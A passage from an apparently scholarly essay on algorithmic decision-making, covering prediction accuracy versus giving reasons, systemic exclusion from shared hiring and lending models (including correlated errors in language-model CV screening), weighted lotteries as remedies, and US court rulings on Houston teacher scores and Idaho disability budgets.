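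An accuracy figure mainly addresses the instrumental concern. Kaminski concludes that no single form of regulation can address all three concerns, and proposes combining due process rights for individuals with oversight of whole systems, which government and companies would carry out together. Her distinction supports the second premise only if dignitary and justificatory concerns give people claims against decision makers. A strict defender of accuracy would say that these concerns matter only when ignoring them leads to worse results.

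Wang and colleagues doubt that accuracy settles even the instrumental question. They examine "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the hiring software HireVue and the lender Upstart. They identify seven recurring flaws.

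| Flaw | How it undermines the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is not intervention | A forecast does not show which action would help | A student may be likely to drop out only because of a planned move to another city |
| Wrong target | Developers predict something easy to measure | Clients' ratings stand in for a tutor's ability |
| Different population | The people scored differ from those in the training data | Courts across the US use a tool built on a small sample of Ohio defendants |
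| Limits to prediction | Chance and missing facts keep accuracy low | The seller of a tool for detecting sepsis reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study found 0.63 |
| Unequal errors between groups | If groups differ in their rates of the outcome, calibrated scores cannot give them equal false positive rates | COMPAS wrongly labels Black defendants high risk more often |
| Poor contestability | Explanations and appeals use up the savings from automation | Defendants cannot correct the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
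| Gaming | People improve the measure without improving what it stands for | Applicants fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement |

A prediction can be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. The pattern was real because the hospital tended to send these patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If the hospital had given them less care because of their low scores, it would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

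Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until developers show how they avoid these flaws. At present, they say, civil society has to prove harm in each case. Their evidence is weaker for some systems than for others. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, it was partial or circumstantial for all seven flaws. They chose the eight systems partly because the decisions were consequential, so the sample cannot show how common the flaws are elsewhere. Some of the flaws also affect human decisions, since a manager can hire on the wrong criterion or be misled by a padded CV. They accept that a flawed system might still be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm.

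The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others have argued that many policy decisions need only a good forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem as simple as that. A loan refusal comes fairly close, since the lender mainly wants to know whether the applicant would repay on the terms offered. Setting her interest rate is less simple, because the rate can affect whether she repays.

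Some companies have not even shown that their systems are accurate. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that vendors of hiring software often advertise audits for bias but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether their tools predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video interview tool found that it gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat every demographic group equally without being accurate. Narayanan thinks it would also demean applicants, who have to guess what will raise their scores.

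### The case for the more accurate method

If a system has passed honest tests and predicts better than the alternatives, the first argument for relying on it is that every general rule misjudges someone. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* that generalising about people is sometimes appropriate and just. His example in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) is car insurance, where most people accept that companies set rates using statistics about groups of drivers. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, reports his view that classification is unavoidable and sometimes desirable.

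Schauer also argued that seemingly individual decisions depend on generalisations. A loan officer who meets the woman and finds her trustworthy is relying on past experience of people who spoke and behaved as she does. If this is right, she cannot object merely that the lender judged her by what others did, since an interviewer would do the same less openly. FindLaw's *Can Stereotyping and Profiling Ever Be Good Things* adds Aristotle's qualification that a just system needs some discretion to correct the cases its rules get wrong. Researchers can test whether discretion makes decisions more accurate.

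*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews about a century of research comparing statistical predictions with expert judgement. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a points system with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men who had appeared before the Illinois parole board. He gave each man a point for every favourable factor out of 21, such as having held a job, and predicted success for those with at least ten. His predictions of success were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% for the first psychiatrist and 80% for the second. His predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The formula was only slightly more accurate than the first psychiatrist on successes and tied with the second on failures, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. The psychiatrists had also made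 no prediction for some men whose cases they considered too uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected many more such comparisons, starting in the 1950s. In a later review of 136 predictions, formulas beat human experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of cases, and the two were roughly level in 48%. Experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%. In another review, of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%. Recht adds that a formula can still do badly if its builders choose uninformative facts or let it go out of date.

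Human decision-makers are also inconsistent. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples twice, and the two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61. In another study, experts' estimates of how long the same programming task would take varied by 71%. A borrower whose loan depends on which officer reviews her file, or on which day, is in much the same position as one whose loan depends on a model's random seed.

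Software can reduce this inconsistency without replacing the people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Participants who saw a model's estimates during the review became more accurate, and agreed with each other more, than those who only reviewed their own. In a milder intervention, the software picked out pairs of apartments that a participant had ranked in the opposite order from most people and asked the participant to compare them again. This also helped, but less. Researchers can check price estimates against the listed prices, but they have no comparable way to check a decision about what someone deserves. If officers who disagree start to follow the same mistaken model, their decisions become more consistent but not more accurate.

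Barocas and colleagues reject the argument, made by some people, that software should be excused from giving reasons because human minds are black boxes too. Decisions about credit, jobs or university places are usually made by organisations, under formal procedures that include reasons and a chance to object, and seldom by one person acting alone. Barocas and colleagues quote the law professor Katherine Strandburg, who argues that these procedures require reasons precisely because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to error. On this view, evidence of human inconsistency is a reason to check both people and software.

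Defenders of accuracy can also point to the people whom a less accurate method would harm. The invented lender's formula refuses 175 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants. Suppose its loan officers would refuse 220. They would approve 60 of the good borrowers whom the formula refuses, but refuse 105 whom it approves. If the lender went back to using officers, the woman might be one of the 60, but each of the 105 would then have the same complaint that she has now. A reformer who sympathises with her has to explain why her complaint should count for more than theirs.

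### Whether an average can justify one person's result

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but calls the contest "a rigged game". Once everyone agrees to judge decisions by their average results, he argues, formulas win almost by definition. To see why, group people by what is in their files. Let N be the number of people, n(x) the number with file x, and q(x) the share of those who default. Let V be what a decision is worth once the outcome is known, and d(x) the decision made on file x. Then:

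average value = sum over all files x of [n(x)/N] × [q(x) × V(d(x), default) + (1 − q(x)) × V(d(x), repay)]

The best decision for each file depends only on q(x) and the values V assigns. For people with the woman's file, q(x) is 0.23, so approving one of them is worth 0.23 × (−$5,000) + 0.77 × $1,000 = −$380 on average. Refusing is worth $0 either way. The lender therefore does best to refuse them all, and the calculation uses no other facts about her.

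An officer can sometimes improve on this, but only by noticing something that is not in the file. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl agreed that an expert might spot such exceptions but insisted on counting how often the expert turned out to be right. Suppose a loan officer picks out 20 of every 100 applicants with the woman's file as safer than they look. If three of the 20 default, the lender gains $2,000 by trusting the officer, and if four default, it loses $4,000. So someone who cares only about results still has a reason to hear from applicants, as long as this identifies enough good borrowers to cover its cost.

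The calculation assumes that the average is what matters. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines which decision is best. He points out that the people affected care more about their own result than about the average. The formula's better average therefore cannot show that averages are the right standard for justifying a decision to someone.

Recht also describes an older dispute over this objection. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of young offenders from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He wrote that the individual is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and that the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill later answered similar claims about patients by saying that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn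 nothing from earlier patients. Hill's reply is convincing about prediction, which has to rely on past cases. But people may accept a forecast as the best available and still deny that it justifies a decision based on it.

Pretrial detention is the clearest example of why accuracy may not be enough to justify a decision. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, showed no racial disparity, and observes that people could still dispute whether a court should detain someone for what they might do. Critics say such detention fails to respect people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law, an objection that better forecasts would not answer. The objection is weaker against a lender, which withholds its own money and does not take away anyone's freedom.

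Wang and colleagues give a less extreme example, set in the fictional state of West Dakota. Many American states let people drive at 16 if they pass a test. West Dakota instead uses a model to predict each applicant's chance of an accident and refuses the riskiest, whatever their age. Suppose that, as the state hopes, accidents among teenage drivers fall by 15% and 10% more teenagers get licences. Families still could not know in advance when a child would qualify, and applicants who were refused would not know why. Wang and colleagues think the scheme is obviously a bad idea, and many people would probably agree, even though an age limit is a much cruder predictor. Schauer's defence of generalisation applies equally to the age limit and the model, so people can accept that general rules misjudge some individuals without having to accept whichever rule predicts best.

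*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) raises an objection to automated decisions that would apply even if the systems were unbiased. It draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who valued people's capacity to begin something new and to reach judgements together as equals. Software that learns from old cases leaves little room for either. But loan and benefits offices seldom left much room for them before automation, and the article acknowledges that unequal power often makes such joint judgement impossible. The argument is more useful for deciding which areas of life to keep free of automation than for criticising a particular credit score.

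A defender of accuracy could offer a reason addressed to the woman herself, and not just to the lender's shareholders. Before anyone knew whom the lender would refuse, every applicant had a better chance of a correct decision under this system than under any other. If this is a good reason, the second premise is false, at least for systems where the claim is true.

The invented lender cannot give this answer, because it put profit ahead of accuracy when it chose its threshold. Even a lender that aimed only at accuracy could not use the answer to justify choosing a model that rejects the applicant from several equally accurate ones. She could also reply that she never had the same chance as everyone else, because under the formula everybody with a file like hers is refused, including those who would repay. The answer is more persuasive if the lender looked for the most accurate method, left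 out facts that should not count and gave her a chance to correct her file, but then it is relying on more than accuracy.

### When reasons cost some accuracy

Lenders sometimes have to choose between a slightly better prediction and one they can explain. Wang and colleagues report that FICO tried complex machine learning models, found them only slightly better than simpler ones, and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them. Suppose the invented lender has the same choice, with these results for every 1,000 applicants:

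| | Simple formula | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have repaid | 175 | 165 |
| Approved, defaults | 35 | 33 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 80.2% |
| Lender's gain | $450,000 | $470,000 |
| What a refused applicant can learn | How much each fact in her file counted | Only her score |

Someone who thinks accuracy is what matters would choose the complex model, because the simple formula denies loans to ten good borrowers so that other people can have reasons. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* argues generally against requiring explainable AI. Such a requirement reduces performance somewhat, and it assumes that people already have a list of acceptable considerations to compare the explanation with. The article argues that having such a list would rule out using machine learning for the decision.

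Creel and Hellman's argument would let the lender choose either, provided the lender had made no promise about its method and did not discriminate. Vredenburgh would let it use the complex model and explain the results with a simpler rule. But the simpler rule will not always match the model. If the two agree on 95% of applicants, then for 50 people in every 1,000 the explanation will support the opposite of the decision they received. Many of them will probably be close to the threshold, where applicants have the most reason to dispute the decision.

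Wang and colleagues would prefer the simple formula, since they list simple, interpretable models among their remedies. They also cite evidence that such models often give up little accuracy. Across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning. One model that used two facts about a defendant performed nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

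Giving reasons might also help the lender recover good borrowers it loses by using the simple formula. If ten of the 175 good borrowers whom the formula refuses could use their explanations to correct mistakes in their files, the lender would approve as many good borrowers as it would with the complex model. It would have to pay someone to check the corrections, and some bad borrowers might learn how to present themselves better. A lender could test whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks by explaining a sample of refusals.

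The balance would be different in a hospital. If the complex model found ten more cases of pneumonia in every 1,000 patients, most patients would probably choose it over an explainable one, because they and their doctors both want the right diagnosis. A borrower's interests partly conflict with a lender's, and a defendant's conflict almost entirely with a prosecutor's. A defendant given an unexplained score has to trust a system that the other side may have chosen, and would have good reason to give up some accuracy for the chance to contest the score.

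## When many institutions use the same score

If one lender refuses a borrower, she can usually try another. But if every lender buys its scores from the same company, the woman with the 23% score will get the same answer wherever she applies. This is systemic exclusion, in which most or all decision-makers in a field reject the same person because they use the same or similar systems. Creel and Hellman argue that isolated arbitrary refusals usually don't wrong anyone, but they regard systemic exclusion as a serious moral problem.

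Creel and Hellman argue that someone who cannot get credit or work anywhere may be unable to develop her abilities or choose how to live, and that many moral theories would object to this. The harm grows with the share of the field that rejects her and with the importance of what the field provides. They say that harm on this scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary system has none because it serves its users' aims badly. An accurate system at least helps lenders avoid losses, but they think this may not justify severe exclusion.

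On this view, making the system less arbitrary would not solve the problem. Passing the usual fairness tests would not either, since a system can err equally often in every group and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore want remedies that make decisions less uniform.

The argument doesn't establish who owes the justification. Each lender can truthfully say that it refused the applicant only one loan, and that the other lenders would have refused her whatever it did. The duty is easier to assign to a vendor that serves most of a field, or to a regulator. Creel and Hellman suggest that the state could prohibit one company's algorithms from dominating a sector.

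### Measuring rejection by everyone

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan use the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many deciders rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to similar algorithms and proposed a way to measure one possible result, outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get bad outcomes from every decider. If k deciders each judge everyone, and decider i fails a share fᵢ of them, then:

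homogenisation = (share of people whom all k deciders fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

"Failing" someone can mean rejecting them or making a mistake about them. The denominator is the share of people whom every decider would fail if the deciders' failures were independent. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence, and a higher ratio means that the deciders fail the same people more often than they would by chance.

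Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. The table compares three cases. In the middle one, all five employers share a test that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, and the rest of their errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | One shared test | One shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
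| Wrongly rejected by at least one | 6,723 | 5,977 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly rejected by all five | 3 | 501 | 2,000 |
| Homogenisation | 1 | 157 | 625 |

Independent errors shut out 0.032% of qualified applicants (0.2⁵), while a shared system shuts out 20%. An auditor of any one employer would find the same error rate in all three cases. The employers together make 10,000 wrongful rejections in every case, so sharing a system concentrates the errors on fewer people without adding any. The middle column shows that a small shared component can cause nearly all of the exclusion.

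The ratio does not measure how many people are shut out. If the five employers shared a system that wrongly rejected only 1% of qualified applicants, the ratio would be 100 million, even though the number shut out would fall from 2,000 to 100. When the measure counts all rejections rather than only mistaken ones, it also includes people whom every employer was right to reject. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of someone who applies for lawyer jobs without having passed the bar exam.

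### Shared data and shared base models

Breaking up a dominant vendor might not be enough, because its rivals may train their models on the same records. Creel and Hellman note that good data are expensive and that law may limit which data a lender can use, so competing firms often use similar sources. American medical software, for example, has been trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

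The 2022 experiments tested whether sharing data has this effect. In one of them, Bommasani and colleagues trained three models on US census data to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They counted the people all three models got wrong. Models trained on the same people's records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on different people from the same survey, although their overall error rates were almost identical. There were exceptions, and the effect was far clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could have missed it.

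Sharing a base model gave mixed results. A base model, or foundation model, is a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. In recognising earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared base made errors that were less homogenised than those of models trained from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite and suggested that the base model's broader data had kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among the models with a shared base, errors were more homogenised when the researchers left the base unchanged than when they retrained all of it.

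Developers can also produce similar systems without sharing anything directly. Ganesh and colleagues argue that when developers adopt popular designs and settings out of habit, their separately built models behave alike.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Until recently there was little evidence about whether real decision-makers reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 3.4 million people for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like the employer's current staff. It kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them if the person applied for another job.

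On average, the models advised against 41.8% of applications, and the researchers think employers very probably rejected those applicants. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had turned away 41.8% of applicants independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others. The study's own baseline allowed for this, and the observed rate was still higher than that baseline at every number of applications.

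Some employers used exactly the same model, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. Most of the excess probably arose because different models gave similar weight to the same game results.

The researchers also tested whether applying more widely would have helped. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and even the least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations, each leading only to review by a human recruiter. Since nobody could apply for every position, they then drew each applicant's positions from a set linked to the ones that person had applied for. Applicants needed 25 applications each to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

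For comparison, the study reanalysed an experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what one would expect if the companies had decided independently. But Kline's team had made the applications about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ much more, and human recruiters might often agree about them too. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from employers sharing a vendor.

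Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well. Most people in the data had applied for only one position through pymetrics, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly.

The researchers also found racial disparities in the records. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Every racial group passed this test when the researchers pooled all positions, so an audit of the vendor's overall figures would have found nothing wrong. But when they tested positions separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

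### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers that use language models from different suppliers to read CVs may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Some of the gap may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so if employers all switch to better models, their decisions may become more alike.

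The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms picked their models at random, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants by chance. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

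More recent models show a similar pattern. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten models a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which one to invite for an interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions and behave as they want. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. If a coin toss had decided each model's preference, the rate would have been about 1%.

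Much of this increase probably came from better judgement. The candidates' skills, degrees and past job titles explained 16.5% of the variation in the later models' choices, up from 9.3%. If all ten models always picked the better candidate, half of the candidates in this experiment would be rejected by every model. A high exclusion rate therefore does not show that the models are arbitrary. This may be the harder case that Creel and Hellman describe, in which deciders have a reason for each rejection but the combined harm is still great.

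The age gap is harder to defend. The researchers changed only names and graduation dates, yet the models excluded 20.1% of the candidates with earlier graduation dates and 14.5% of the others. After post-training, the gap was larger and eight of the ten models were less favourable to older candidates. An older applicant could not avoid this by applying to an employer with a different supplier. The experiment used short invented profiles and fairly small models, so the figures may differ for the systems employers use.

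Bone and colleagues point out that a single firm can hardly detect such a pattern, since it sees only its own decisions. They want regulators to measure how much different firms' biases overlap. Regulators could not do this with the existing American reports on staff demographics, because those reports do not track individuals across employers.

### Who gains when employers agree

Employers that agree about applicants do not necessarily hire fewer people. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 30 firms with one vacancy each chose among 60 applicants, so 30 people were left without a job whatever method the firms used. When all the firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked more on average, because the top candidates had many offers to choose from. The firms did worse than with a variety of models, because they all repeated one model's mistakes. They did best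 with the latest model from each developer, which suggests that an employer may gain more from using an accurate model than from using a different one from other employers.

Uniform decisions also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When the firms shared a model, applicants who applied to all 30 were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, but when the firms chose at random, they were about seven times as likely. Varied decisions therefore give the most help to people who have time to send many applications.

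These results weaken the case against monoculture if we only care how many people find work this month. They do less to address Creel and Hellman's concern that the same people are rejected every time. If the 30 firms hire again next year with the same model, the same 30 applicants will tend to be left out again.

### The case for lotteries

Creel and Hellman's main remedy is to keep several models that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each decision. An applicant whom one model misjudges then has a chance with the next employer, and every successful applicant is still chosen because a good model favoured her. The draws would have to be separate, because if a vendor drew one model each morning and used it for all its clients, the same people would be rejected by every client that day.

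*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that choosing among equally good models can reduce homogenisation only if the choices lead to sufficiently different outcomes for individuals. A random choice among the Catalan models of reoffending, for example, would have changed few results, because those models mostly agreed.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make a broader case that draws on the philosopher John Broome. On Broome's account, people can have a claim to something scarce because they need it, deserve it or are well qualified for it. If two patients have almost equal claims to one kidney, always giving it to the patient with the slightly stronger claim treats the other claim as worth nothing. Broome would hold a lottery in which the chance of winning depends on the strength of the claim:

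chance of winning = strength of the person's claim / total strength of all claims

If the patients' claims are measured by their chances of surviving after a transplant, and those chances are 51% and 49%, each patient would get the kidney with that same probability. The patient who lost would at least have had a chance. Jain and colleagues add that software only estimates the strength of a claim, so a decider who always follows the estimate treats it as more certain than it is.

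This reasoning does not fit well with Creel and Hellman's view of isolated refusals, although Creel co-wrote both papers. If a well-qualified applicant has a claim to a job, an employer that ignores her qualifications seems to treat her unfairly even if every other employer would hire her.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can themselves be very unfair. If one patient had a 99% chance of survival and another had a 1% chance, the second would sometimes win, and the first would have good reason to complain. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which settles the strongest and weakest claims without chance and draws lots only for claims near the cut-off.

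Suppose five employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants, and each has 20 interviews to offer. Without a lottery, they all interview the same top 20, and the other 80 people get no interview. With a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top 10 and draws 10 more from the 20 people ranked 11th to 30th. If those 20 have equal chances and the employers draw separately, each of them has about a 3% chance of missing all five interviews. On average, about 71 of the 100 applicants would get no interview. The lottery greatly improves the chances of people just below the cut-off, but it doesn't help a good applicant whom the shared system has wrongly ranked 60th.

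In simulations by Jain and colleagues, a partial lottery that lowered deciders' expected results by about 2% reduced the share of people rejected by every decider by more than 20%, provided there were more than two deciders. They also used Swiss records to simulate choosing people for job-search help. When one type of model picked the quarter of people most at risk, 64.3% of those chosen became long-term unemployed. When the researchers retrained the model 11 times and filled about a third of the places by lottery among people on whom the versions disagreed, the figure was 64.1%. A decider who cares only about results would have little reason to object to such a small loss.

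Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant's case individually rather than allocate a scarce resource. They also argue that inconsistency among human decision-makers does not already provide enough variety, because prejudice tends to direct the bad outcomes at the same groups.

### Consistency against variety

The remedies for systemic exclusion conflict with some remedies for inconsistent models. Suppose half of all random seeds give the woman a score of 19% and the other half give her 23%. If five lenders each train a network with their own seed, there is only about a 3% chance that all five will refuse her. But her result at any one lender depends on a seed that has nothing to do with her. If each lender instead averages many networks, her result no longer depends on the seed, but they all score her at about 21% and refuse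 her.

Whether a shared score is worse for an applicant than varied models depends partly on whether she can apply elsewhere. When only one institution makes the decision, such as a benefits office, varied models cannot give her a second chance, so consistency matters more. In lending or hiring, she may be better off if institutions disagree. She might still find a lottery hard to accept, because it would not explain why she lost and the next applicant won.

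Institutions can also introduce variety without relying on chance. Jain, Creel, Wilson and Vinith Suriyakumar have argued for algorithmic pluralism, a situation in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. Employers could move towards it by looking for different qualities or by letting applicants choose among several kinds of assessment. An applicant whom one employer rejected would then know that the next would judge her on something else, and each employer could still give its reasons. But employers often want similar qualities, and an employer that pays for its own assessment bears the whole cost while applicants get most of the benefit.

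Public opinion may be another obstacle to lotteries. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 American adults about what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. Participants chose between pairs of options for one of eight kinds of decision, including tax audits, tumour detection and airline upgrades. They most often preferred to let a human expert decide, and they liked a random choice least. They also strongly opposed the usual practice of keeping one model and ignoring the disagreement.

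Asking a human expert could also add variety, if experts at different institutions judge people differently. But the survey is weak evidence about systemic exclusion. None of its eight decisions was about hiring or lending, and Meyer and colleagues asked how to settle a disagreement between two models, not what to do about a person whom every institution rejects. Someone who dislikes a lottery at one employer might still prefer it to being rejected by all five employers.

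## What courts have required of government algorithms

People who depend on a single public body for benefits, a job or release from prison cannot turn to another that might score them differently, but they may be able to sue. American courts have ruled on software used to rate teachers, set disability budgets, allocate home care, accuse people of fraud and inform prison sentences. Judges have mostly asked whether people could understand and check their own results, or whether the agency had followed the rules for adopting its method. They have seldom asked whether the method was any good, and two courts that did reached opposite conclusions.

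### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a system called EVAAS. It compared the average improvement of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the resulting score by its standard error, which measures how far the score could be off by chance:

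teacher gain index = EVAAS score / standard error of that score

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. For example, a teacher who scored −6 with a standard error of 2 would have an index of −3. If her standard error were 4, perhaps because she taught fewer pupils, the same score would give an index of −1.5 and put her in a higher category.

In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of them left in each of three school years, far fewer than this goal required. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

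In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs. Because the teachers wanted an injunction and not damages, they had to show only a realistic threat of losing those jobs.

Texas law gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing, a representative and the right to question witnesses, but she had no way to check her score. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake. Recalculating one score meant paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change every other teacher's score. Smith concluded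 that a teacher could verify her own score only if she had the data used to score every teacher.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after failing drug tests. An appeals court held that they were denied due process because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. Smith thought the teachers' claim was stronger in one respect, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine but researchers disagree on how to measure good teaching. The district argued that a hearing officer might treat the score as only one factor. Smith answered that, given the district's policies, it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score.

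For this claim, Smith considered a score accurate if SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. He treated whether the method measured good teaching as a separate question, so a score that teachers could reproduce exactly would have passed this test even if it was a poor measure of their teaching.

### How little rationality review demands

The teachers raised that separate question under substantive due process. They argued that the scores were biased by class type and size, highly volatile, sensitive to the choice of model and test, and at odds with other measures of good teaching. Smith rejected the claim even assuming all these criticisms were right. The district needed only a rational connection between the scores and its aim of having effective teachers, and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Smith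 wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results".

He drew on three rulings about similar systems in Florida and Tennessee. One gave examples of measures that would fail, such as rating Tennessee teachers by Arizona pupils' test scores or by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. Another held that Tennessee could rely on a 68% confidence level because a court can decide a civil trial on 51%.

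That comparison confuses the confidence level with the chance that a particular rating is right. At a 68% confidence level, about 32% of exactly average teachers will get scores that look different from average. If 900 of 1,000 teachers were exactly average, the system would wrongly single out about 288 of them. Even if it also correctly singled out all 100 of the others, nearly three-quarters of the teachers it singled out would be average.

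The teachers also lost their vagueness and equal protection claims. Smith held that a rule can be clear enough to follow even if it is unfair or prone to error.

The procedural claim never went to trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, and paid $237,000 towards legal costs. Under the settlement's terms, a district with an open formula could still dismiss teachers based on equally imprecise scores.

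A state court in New Mexico suspended all consequences of teachers' value-added scores until the state could prove that the system was reliable, valid and fair, the National Education Policy Center reports. This demanded more of the state than the Houston case, where the teachers had to show that the method was irrational. The trial at which New Mexico was to present its evidence was repeatedly postponed.

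### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in their own homes instead of institutions. An assessor visits each person once a year and fills in a form, and software converts the answers into a budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and adjusted for her other needs. The services she chose could not cost more than the total.

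Some participants sued in 2012 after the state cut their budgets. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a history of the case by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says the state at first called its formula a trade secret. In 2015 an appeals court upheld an order against the cuts because the state's letters had not explained why budgets had fallen.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill then examined the software in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The state had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 because the rest contained errors or gaps. One record gave a budget of $24 million. State employees estimated that the tool produced inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants, or 360 to 540 people. They knew that it needed recalibrating every year, but nobody had done this or checked how many budgets were too low.

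The state had once let an employee reconsider the software's figure, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets rose. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to complain, so 62% was not the error rate for all budgets. But the state had since abolished the reconsideration step. It defended the tool by noting that participants spent less than their budgets on average. Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". Critics of statistical decisions make a similar point about accuracy.

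### The *Mathews* test, step by step

Winmill used the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide what the state had to add to its appeals.

The first was about a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages that assessors used to score each person's abilities and behaviour. Participants could look at it but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The second was about the standard for raising a budget. Managers could raise one only if a person's "health and safety" required it, but no law or regulation defined the phrase, and the managers did not explain their refusals.

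| Factor | Using the booklet at a hearing | Defining "health and safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars | Cuts affected care that people relied on |
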